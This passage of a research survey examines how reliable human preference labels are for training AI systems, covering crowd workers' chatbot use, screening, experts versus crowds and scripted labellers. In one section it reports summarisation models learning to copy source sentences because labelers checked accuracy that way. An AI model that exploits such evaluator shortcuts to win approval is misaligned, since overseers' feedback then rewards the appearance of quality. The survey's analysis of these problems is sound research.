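Wu's experiment bears more directly on the written reasons labellers give than on the labels themselves. A labeller who can sensibly explain a choice they never made can presumably also explain a careless click, so a plausible reason is poor evidence that the person thought before choosing. The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling and Wu did not ask people to choose again.

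## How reliable are paid crowd workers?

Crowd workers have no reason to care which method wins, so they can give an outside opinion, which co-authors can't. They can also label far more comparisons than a team of authors could. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers from 3,603 workers in five countries. Having several workers label each query reduces random errors. If three workers each make independent mistakes on 15% of queries, their majority answer is wrong on only about 6%.

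Crowd workers also resemble a system's ordinary users more closely than its designers do, but they can still be unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues wanted their workers to match each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, education and ethnicity. The final group differed significantly from that target, and everyone in it had to know some English. A small study that recruits whoever signs up is probably even less representative.

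### Haste and shortcuts

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from about $41 to $93. Answers from local students in a pilot cost about $69 per 100. Crowd work is therefore not always cheaper, even without counting the time spent finding bad answers.

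Workers who pay attention may still take shortcuts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers had to penalise inaccurate summaries, but their instructions didn't mention copying. Some labelers checked whether a summary's sentences came straight from the source, a quick way to confirm accuracy. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had learned to copy whole sentences. The labelers significantly preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to the first three sentences of the article.

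The researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the shortcut. They also warned against using the same workforce to both train and evaluate a model.

A shortcut like this can favour one method in an experiment even though the worker has no stake in the result. If one method copies more than another, workers who look for copying will tend to prefer its output. Blinding won't prevent this, because the workers are responding to the text, not the method's name.

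### Do workers ask a chatbot?

A worker who wants to save effort can now ask a language model for the answer. The high early estimates of how many workers do this came from tasks that made it tempting. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), researchers asked 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to summarise scientific abstracts in July 2023. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite an estimate from that period that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. A language model saves much less time when the task is to choose between two clips of a robot.

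*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of their answers clearly came from a chatbot. This figure is also widely cited, but it is an upper limit on chatbot use because people copy and paste for other reasons too.

The best measurement so far of how often crowd workers use ChatGPT for their submissions comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026, rather than relying on self-reports or guesses from writing style. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable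 rise over time. About two-thirds of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the formats closest to a preference label. These made up roughly 0.5% of all submissions, too few to matter in most studies. They could still affect a small study, because one heavy user among five labelers might supply a fifth of its labels.

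The true rate could be higher or lower. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure, but about three-quarters also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see. They also couldn't check whether workers submitted ChatGPT's answers.

Amazon Mechanical Turk looks much less reliable than Prolific. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms in July and August 2025, accepting only people with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged anyone who admitted using a language model or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Across two further versions of the survey on Prolific, they flagged one of 100 participants.

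These counts cover written answers, so they don't give the rate for preference labels, and the researchers couldn't confirm their suspicions. But 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Kim and colleagues avoided the platform in 2023 because they were worried about noise, and these findings are now another reason to avoid it.

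Fully automated respondents seem to be a smaller problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of 13 survey companies. At 12 of them, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses contained text that a person probably hadn't written. At the thirteenth, about 16% of 400 responses did. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, so it had an interest in the result.

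Workers who consult the same chatbot can also make inter-rater agreement misleading, because their mistakes are no longer independent. Xu and Malkin asked all their participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. One of the other 153 participants named a scientist.

The usual safeguards catch little chatbot use. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen chatbot answers in their data, and 28 of the 44 took unusually fast work as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots were no faster than the others, and their median time was about four minutes longer. Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. They suspected fewer people of using chatbots, but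 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Workers also risk little by using a chatbot. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Where the instructions clearly forbade AI, researchers approved all 60 of the assisted submissions for which they had made a payment decision. Since a few workers account for most of the chatbot use, tracking workers across studies would probably help more than inspecting each answer.

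### Teaching newcomers to judge robots

*Uni-RLHF* has one of the most fully described labelling procedures in robotics. Yuan and colleagues assembled about 100 paid workers, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions, none of whom had done research in robotics or reinforcement learning. They gave each worker a description of the task and rules for judging it. For each task, they labelled five example queries themselves and explained their choices in detail. For Atari games, they asked workers to play for at least ten minutes before labelling.

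To filter the labels, the researchers included a small set of queries that experts had already labelled and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on that set. They also checked the work as it came in and rewrote the task description when they noticed common problems.

Yuan and colleagues tested these steps on a driving task in which a simulated car turns left at a crossing and moves into a given lane. Expert labels for 300 segments served as the reference. Crowd workers provided five sets of labels for 100 segments under each of three conditions. In the first, workers saw only the task description. In the second, they also saw the five examples with the authors' analysis, and the third added the filter. The authors report that each addition significantly improved accuracy, and that agreement with the experts reached 98%.

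The 98% figure comes from a task with very clear rules. A car that reached the finish beat one that didn't, and a car that left the road or crashed lost to one that did neither. Otherwise, the car with the higher average speed won, and workers could call the pair equal if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. A program could apply these rules. The result shows that newcomers can learn to apply a written rule almost exactly as the people who wrote it do, but it is weak evidence about judgements that nobody can write down so precisely. The students who judged backflips for RIME had no such rules, and nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a hand-written reward function.

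Some of the filter's effect on agreement is also automatic, because it removes labels from people who disagree with the experts. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many labels it removed, so we can't tell whether the workers were good (if it removed one in twenty, for example) or the examples hadn't taught them much (if it removed half).

### How crowd labels compared with scripted ones

Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the crowd labels and on labels from a scripted teacher that used each task's reward function. The table gives average results for IQL, the algorithm that did best overall. The first three rows use the simple reward model and the benchmark's score, and the last row gives the share of successful drives.

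| Tasks | Scripted teacher | Crowd workers | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking, running and hopping datasets | 73.7 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| Six maze datasets | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| Nine robot-hand datasets | 53.5 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| Three driving tasks | 63% | 71% | 70% |

The crowd labels did about as well as the scripted ones. Nearly all of the four-point gap on the robot-hand tasks comes from one hammering dataset, where the score with crowd labels had a standard deviation of 62 across only three runs.

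The researchers also tried two other learning algorithms and a transformer reward model. This gives 18 comparisons of average scores on the robotics tasks. The scripted teacher's labels gave the higher score in 11 and the crowd's labels in seven. The largest difference was 23 points in the scripted teacher's favour, for one algorithm with the simple reward model on the walking, running and hopping tasks. With the transformer, the same algorithm scored eight points higher on the crowd's labels. The source of the labels therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice of algorithm and reward model.

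Crowd labels produced the higher average in each of five Atari games, but the lead was large only in Breakout and Q\*bert. In Pong, the averages were 18.6 and 18.5.

An appendix lists 2,000 queries for every walking and maze dataset. If the published scores used all of them, the crowd-trained models in the AntMaze comparison had two to twenty times as many labels as the models trained on Kim and colleagues' own labels. That difference would be another reason not to attribute the crowd-trained models' better scores to the crowd workers.

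The driving result needs similar caution. On the left turn, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, against 52% for scripted labels. The scripted teacher used a reward that combined eight terms, including small penalties for changing lanes and for taking time. The workers' rules put reaching the finish first, which is also what the success rate measures. So the gain may come less from the workers' judgment than from the instructions the authors gave them, as happened when Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to keep the Ant robot upright.

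### From examples to entrance tests

The best-known language-model studies increasingly selected workers whose judgments matched the researchers'. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers hired workers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and provided instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 40% of the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so even a worker who always agreed with one researcher would often have disagreed with another.

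In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their workers closely. They trained workers on the researchers' choices, selected those who agreed with them, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues did more of the selection before the work began, hiring about 40 contractors using a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers on ranking answers and recognising sensitive content.

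Between 2019 and 2022, the researchers went from instructing a distant workforce to coaching a smaller one, and then to choosing people partly because they already agreed with them. Meta's procedure for Llama 2 was similar. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Meta also tested labelers against its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics, though these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers.

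*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let their crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. The paper interprets this as treating workers as a source of evidence rather than as an extension of the researchers' own judgement.

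### Checking effort instead of agreement

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea with much stricter checks when they collected the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. They told workers to rank answers by their own opinion and to ignore what "the company or others might value". Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

Each worker first completed ten practice tasks. About 9% of the practice tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the request. If the request was for a school science essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about a cruise. Anyone who failed two attention tests had to leave. Workers also wrote reasons for their choices, and reviewers graded a sample. A group of workers could start the main task only when it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and reviewers had rated at least 85%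 of its reasons as medium or high quality.

In the main task, workers had to justify 28% of their choices. The researchers removed workers who repeatedly gave poor reasons, and those who pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. In total, they removed more than 350 workers.

Workers can pass the attention tests whatever their taste in essays, as long as they read the answers. Their written reasons are a weaker check, since people in Wu's experiment often justified choices they had not made. Requiring reasons also gives tired workers more incentive to use a chatbot.

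Screening labelers for effort can also change the results, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they removed the least consistent labelers from a set of harm ratings.

### Whose judgement is in the labels?

Suppose researchers prefer brief answers, while 60% of applicants prefer detailed ones. If applicants must match the researchers' choices on an entrance test where the answers differ mainly in length, nearly everyone who passes will prefer brief answers. A new method whose answers are shorter than the baseline's but otherwise as good would then win about 40% of comparisons judged by all applicants, and nearly all of those judged by the people who passed.

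None of these labelers favours the new method itself, and if the two methods produced answers of similar length, the screening would not affect the comparison. But the researchers who set the screening test often designed the method too, probably to produce the kind of answers they like. The workers who pass could then give the same result the researchers would have given, even if the workers are honest, blinded and indifferent to which method wins.

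Labels may mean little if workers don't share a standard. If one worker rewards speed and another rewards a graceful gait, their combined labels describe neither preference. Christiano and colleagues suspected that differing standards among their contractors had made the training labels less useful. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, so a worker left to their own judgement may supply mostly noise.

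This is a good reason to give workers a standard, but it doesn't justify every way of enforcing one. Yuan and colleagues published their driving rules, so a reader who thinks speed should count for less can see where the labels went wrong. A worker who preferred the car that crashed had plainly broken a rule. When researchers select for agreement on which answer is better overall, they may also select for unwritten tastes that they may not know they have, and that neither they nor their readers can inspect.

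Selecting workers who agree with the researchers is more dangerous when people legitimately disagree. Zhang and colleagues also asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values in response to everyday requests. Preferences varied widely within every country, for example between traditional and secular answers. Selecting for agreement on such requests would remove some of the differences that a study of users' preferences is supposed to measure.

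Researchers can choose test questions that earlier labelers agreed on, rather than relying only on their own judgment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), workers matched quotations from interviews to topics, and the four test questions came from items on which earlier labelers had agreed strongly. Such questions test whether a worker understands the task, although they still favour people who think like the majority. This method works best for clear cases, where a wrong answer most likely means carelessness.

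Another option is to screen the people who give the training labels but not those who judge the finished system. Ouyang and colleagues did this as an additional check, and the unscreened contractors preferred the new models to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened contractors did. The screening therefore doesn't seem to have determined which model won in that study. However, both groups came from the same suppliers, so the unscreened contractors may have shared other habits with the people who gave the training labels.

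## Do experts label better than crowd workers, or only differently?

Researchers use the word "expert" for people with different qualifications. In MultiPref, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, an expert is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) uses it for people with linguistic training and for the researchers who judged summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study. In robotics it can mean anyone who works in the field, including a paper's own authors.

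A degree shows that someone has studied a subject, and agreement among experts shows that they share a standard, but neither guarantees accurate labels. To show that experts are more accurate than crowd workers, researchers need to compare both groups' labels with a reference that doesn't come from the experts, such as a proof that anyone can check or a user's own report of whether an answer helped. If the experts' labels are the reference, crowd workers can at best equal them.

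*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Physicians and patients each rated answers to medical questions on three measures. The physicians gave physician-written answers an average of 5.00 on every measure, while the patients' averages were between 2.1 and 2.5. The physicians' scores had a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that the physician-written answer served as the standard for the others. The patients may have been judging something else, such as whether they could follow the answer, so both sets of scores could be reasonable.

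### Two experts and two crowd workers on every query

The MultiPref dataset allows a direct comparison of experts and crowd workers because both groups judged the same pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two experts and two crowd workers, drawn from a pool of 227 people, judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used these labels to test whether it matters which group researchers hire.

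In MultiPref, the two experts who labeled a pair of answers gave different labels 50.1% of the time. This figure appears to include cases where one expert chose an answer and the other called a tie, and about a quarter of MultiPref's labels are ties. Counted the same way, Dsouza and Kovatchev's students disagreed on 41% of their pairs. MultiPref's experts therefore didn't agree unusually often, although the two groups labeled answers to different queries.

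When the two members of a group disagree, the group has no majority, so any comparison between the groups depends on how the analyst treats these ties. Jha tried several rules for handling them.

| How a split within a group counts | Groups' labels differ | Groups prefer opposite answers | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair left out unless both groups are unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
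| As a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| For A if anyone chose A, otherwise for B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| For B if anyone chose B, otherwise as a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| For A if anyone chose A, otherwise as a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Jha relies mainly on the first rule, which leaves 2,885 pairs and requires no tie-breaking. The 9.2% in that row and the 2.5% below it describe the same roughly 265 pairs, on which both experts chose one answer and both crowd workers chose the other. The percentages differ only because the second rule divides by all 10,461 pairs.

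These reversals don't necessarily mean that experts have different standards, because ordinary labeling noise could produce the whole 9.2%. Suppose the two groups were identical, and every labeler made independent mistakes on 18% of queries. Leaving ties aside, any two labelers would agree on about 70% of queries, close to the 72% that Stiennon and colleagues found among their contractors. When each group's two labelers agreed with each other, the groups would still contradict each other about 9% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) also found opposed preferences on 24% of pairs in another dataset, HelpSteer2, after leaving out pairs on which nobody had a strong preference.

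To separate noise from expertise, one could regroup MultiPref's labels into two groups, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and count the reversals again. If the mixed groups contradicted each other as often as the expert and crowd groups did, the experts' degrees would not be the cause. Jha doesn't report this comparison.

### Why both groups ranked the models identically

In MultiPref, the experts' labels and the crowd workers' labels produced the same ranking of the six models that wrote the answers. Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical, was 1.00, with an interval from 0.867 to 1.00. Six models form 15 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair lowers tau to 1 − 2/15, or 0.867, so the data are compatible with one swap.

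Experts and crowd workers can disagree about individual queries and still rank the models the same way, because a ranking uses only each model's average. If crowd workers prefer a model's answer on 100 pairs where experts reject it, and reject it on another 100 where experts prefer it, its win rate stays the same. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Only the first gap was clearly too large for such changes to close, so the identical rankings were partly luck. Jha estimates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places.

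Adding models to the same range of win rates makes the gaps between them smaller. Jha calculates that changing the group of labelers would have a 28% chance of changing at least one model's rank with six evenly spaced models, an 86% chance with ten, and would almost certainly do so with twenty. The trend is convincing, but the figures are rough. Jha also gets 28% by resampling the real data, but the chance that any model changes rank can't be lower than the 38% chance that one particular pair swaps places. The same calculation with the real gaps instead of even ones gives about 61%.

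Jha found much the same in MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, where recruited experts and the benchmark's authors judged some of the same pairs. On the 246 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups preferred opposite answers 8.5% of the time. They too ranked six models identically, though the interval for tau allows for two swaps in the order.

Individual labels matter more when researchers use them to check an AI judge. Jha compared three such judges with both groups, and all three agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. These figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same answer whichever response came first. In the analysis Jha had planned as the main one, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three intervals touched zero. The difference is therefore small, and it isn't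 evidence that the crowd was right. But an AI judge's measured rate of agreement with people depends partly on which people the researchers hired.

### Judging empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer difference between experts and crowd workers. The study used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Labelers rated each conversation on scales for 21 questions, grouped into four sets, such as whether the helper encouraged the other person to say more.

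The median weighted kappa for agreement between two experts was 0.58 across the questions. Agreement between the crowd's average rating and the experts' median rating was lower, at 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the median of the values in its table is 0.33.) Crowd workers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. A higher rating is harsher on the three questions about faults, such as dismissing someone's emotions, so the crowd was more generous than the experts on at least 15 questions.

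In one conversation, the helper replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought the remark validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed that the helper understood.

The three experts co-wrote the paper. Two were senior communication professors, and the third had trained with one of them. Their agreement therefore comes partly from having learned the same theory, so the study can't show how well experts from different traditions would agree.

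In one set of nine questions, labelers predicted how much a reply would make its recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for. The recipients had already rated how the replies made them feel, which provided an independent reference. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

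Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the recipients and the crowd workers were being polite, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowd had no special insight. Even if they are right, the recipient's own answer is the most direct evidence of how a reply made them feel, and the experts predicted it poorly. The experts' ratings are more useful for judging whether a reply follows the theory of good emotional support.

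### When experts disagree with each other

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, they rated eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5, without knowing which of four models had written it.

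The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.087 for how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits to 0.295 for active listening. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on those about ADHD, but the average disagreement was only 0.14 points larger for suicidal thoughts than for ADHD on a five-point scale.

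The psychiatrists applied different rules when they rated replies on the chatbot's limits. One gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 or 5. Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203. A constant gap between a strict rater and a lenient one is enough to make alpha negative, so the value need not mean, as Jafari and colleagues take it to, that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others tended to score it low.

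A constant gap between raters' scores would matter much less for preference labels. If one psychiatrist gives two replies a 2 and another gives both a 4, they agree that neither reply is better. These psychiatrists would probably disagree less often in direct comparisons than the study's figures suggest, although nobody asked them to make any.

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and that better measurement wouldn't resolve it. That is plausible, but the participants in Wu's experiment also gave good reasons for choices they had never made. A written rule about whether replies must mention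 that they come from an AI would probably have removed much of the disagreement about limits, without settling whether replies ought to mention it.

The psychiatrists agreed with one another much less than the empathy experts did. One likely reason is that Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialities and approaches, while the empathy experts had similar training. The difference isn't due to the statistics, because the two studies' measures are nearly equivalent, or to the amount of preparation, because the empathy experts received only a brief overview.

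The tasks also differed. The empathy experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as whether the helper explored the person's experiences (0.76), and much less about whether the helper had conveyed an understanding of those experiences (0.29). The psychiatrists had to estimate the risk to someone they knew almost nothing about. Kumar and colleagues had also chosen many of their conversations to include very high and very low crowd ratings, and people agree more easily about examples that differ widely.

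*The Persona Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern among clinicians comparing chatbot answers. They agreed moderately about which answer was safer, with a kappa of 0.43 when they were at least fairly confident. They had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments about which answer was better justified.

### Guiding robots and judging summaries

*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) trained the same system on labels from four sources. A simulated agent had to find its way through four connected rooms, and labelers chose which of two positions was closer to the goal.

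| Who labelled | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 66 | 445 |
| Mostly computer science and robotics experts, recruited by mailing list and unconnected with the project | 29 | 752 |
| An acquaintance of the authors with no knowledge of robotics | 1 | 327 |
| An expert very familiar with the project and its algorithm | 1 | 341 |

The agent learned the task from all four sets of labels, and Balsells and colleagues report that it performed no worse with labels from non-experts. The study compares experts and non-experts more directly than most robotics studies, but on an easy task, since anyone who can read a floor plan can see which position is closer to the goal. The learning method also tolerates labeling mistakes, because the labels only guide where the agent explores next, and the agent learns how to move from its own experience.

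The groups also gave different numbers of labels, and the researchers had excluded 12 of the 78 crowd workers for failing test questions or not finishing. The result is good evidence that this task needs no expertise, but weak evidence about tasks where a layperson might miss something, such as judging whether a movement would damage a robot. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), which introduced the method that Balsells and colleagues built on, used labels from 109 unpaid acquaintances of the researchers. About 39% of them had a graduate or professional degree, so they may not resemble ordinary crowd workers either.

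Summaries take more skill to judge. Gooding and colleagues cite studies from 2010 and 2021 that found no correlation between crowd workers' ratings of summaries and experts' ratings, and conclude that crowd workers should not judge summaries. The studies used the experts' ratings as the reference, so they show that the groups differed but not which was right. Training can also remove much of the difference. Stiennon and colleagues trained and selected contractors who agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

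Even among well-trained labelers, agreement depends on how researchers ask the question. Gooding and colleagues had six people with at least six months' experience of judging summaries choose the best of five. The average agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.59. It fell to 0.46 when they used a new screen on which they could highlight words and had to rank the best summaries. Unfamiliarity with the screen may explain part of the drop, since kappa had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 labels.

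### A sign that an expert is more accurate

Crowd workers can sometimes match an expert after much less training. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first asked crowd workers for one overall judgement, and agreement between workers was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). They then split the task in two, and six workers who had passed a qualification test judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A domain expert who couldn't see their answers later judged 120 of the comments and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (kappa of 0.73).

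The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.47. Even without an answer key, this suggests that the expert was more accurate. If two people make independent mistakes at rates ε₁ and ε₂, and the correct answers are evenly split between two options, their kappa is (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). The workers' kappa of 0.47 then implies an error rate of about 16% for each worker, and the expert's kappa of 0.65 with the workers implies an error rate of about 3% for the expert.

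These rates are illustrative, because the comments weren't evenly split and the expert may have shared some of the workers' mistakes. But an expert who only applied a different standard would probably have agreed with the workers less often than the workers agreed with each other. Researchers could make the same comparison with MultiPref, where every pair has labels from two crowd workers and two experts.

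### When expertise is worth the cost

*Multimodal RewardBench* paid experts $250 an hour to judge answers in mathematics and 30 specialist subjects. Balsells and colleagues paid crowd workers about $15 an hour. If an expert makes random mistakes on 5% of closely matched queries and a crowd worker on 20%, the (1 − 2ε)² rule gives the expert's label 0.81 of the information in a clean label and the crowd worker's 0.36. One expert label is then worth 2.25 crowd labels. At those hourly rates, it costs about 17 times as much as a crowd label if both work equally fast, so hiring more crowd workers is a far cheaper way to reduce random error alone.

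Experts are worth the money when most crowd workers would make the same mistake. If most crowd workers can't spot a dangerous dose in a confident medical answer, a majority vote among a hundred of them will still approve it, but one pharmacist could catch the error.

Laypeople's impressions are a poor substitute for expert knowledge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, however, the laypeople tended to trust the answers that the physicians rated as more accurate. The sample was small, but choosing the answer that laypeople find easiest to understand could favour a less accurate one.

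A physician's rating is still an opinion, and a confirmed diagnosis would be a better reference. Where a computer can run code or check a proof, researchers may need experts mainly to write the tests and to judge what the tests leave out.

Experts are also useful when a task has a specialised standard that others would have to learn. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* gives the example of a DeepMind team that asked labelers whether a chatbot had broken specific rules, such as not giving financial advice. Someone who works in finance may recognise advice that an ordinary reader would take for general information. Researchers should still check that the experts apply the rule in the same way, since the psychiatrists did not.

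If a study is meant to measure which of two answers ordinary users prefer, experts are the wrong labelers unless they are also the users. A patient who prefers the simpler explanation isn't wrong because a doctor prefers the more technical one. Hiring doctors would change whose preferences the experiment measures. If doctors differ as much as the three psychiatrists did, the result could also depend on which doctors the researchers hired.

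## Can scripted teachers or AI judges replace human labelers?

Most studies that train simulated robots from preferences get their main results from a scripted teacher, a program that labels queries using a known reward function. Its labels cost almost nothing, and researchers can repeat an experiment as often as they like. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) recommend scripted labels as a core part of any evaluation because these labels allow consistent and fair comparisons between methods. The researchers also warn that scripted labels don't reproduce the fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding, delay and disagreement found in human feedback.

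A scripted teacher labels every arm of an experiment by the same rule, which removes the risk that an author labels one arm more carefully than another. But the rule can still favor one arm. Scripted teachers usually pick the segment with the higher total reward, so a reward model based on the assumption that people judge by regret would be at a disadvantage, even if it described real people better.

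### Programs that imitate human mistakes

The usual scripted teacher is also never wrong about the reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic, so in *B-Pref* they wrote five versions, each with a single flaw. In the table, a and b are the total rewards of segments A and B.

| Flaw | What the program does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Prefers A with probability exp(βa) / (exp(βa) + exp(βb)) | β = 1 |
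| Short-sightedness | Multiplies the reward k steps before the end of a segment by γ^k | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both totals are below a threshold | 10% of the current policy's average total for a segment |
| Ties | Calls the segments equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold | The same 10% |
| Mistakes | Reverses the correct label with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |

The random-choice program chooses at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always choosing the higher total as β grows. At β = 1 it follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs 27% of the time when the totals are one point apart and 0.7% of the time when they are five points apart. The mistakes program errs on one query in ten, no matter how obvious the answer is. The short-sighted program gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment about 65% of the weight, like a person who mostly remembers how a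 clip ended.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when the labels came from programs that made mistakes or chose at random. In a further test on one walking robot, the researchers added the 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used, but it barely helped.

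Skipped comparisons and ties did no such harm. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they even led to better policies than perfect labels did. A perfect scripted teacher has to name a winner even when two segments differ trivially, so the reward model may learn a distinction that doesn't matter.

Scripted teachers are useful for testing whether a method still works with careless labels, but they can't test whether it works with an author's labels, because none of the five flaws simulates a labeler who favors one arm of the experiment or misunderstands the task.

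### A scripted teacher against a crowd

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared perfect scripted labels with crowd labels for training a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. The researchers recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries through an internal crowdsourcing platform and collected about 280,000 answers.

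Training paused for labels ten times. In each round, the software chose 200 pairs of segments, and 50 people judged each pair. They could prefer either segment, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped pairs labeled "cannot tell" and trained the reward model on a random 100 of the rest. The last round came after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

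The table gives each policy's score as a fraction of the score of a policy trained directly on the true reward. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| When measured | Labels | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
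| Average up to the last round | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average after the last round | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

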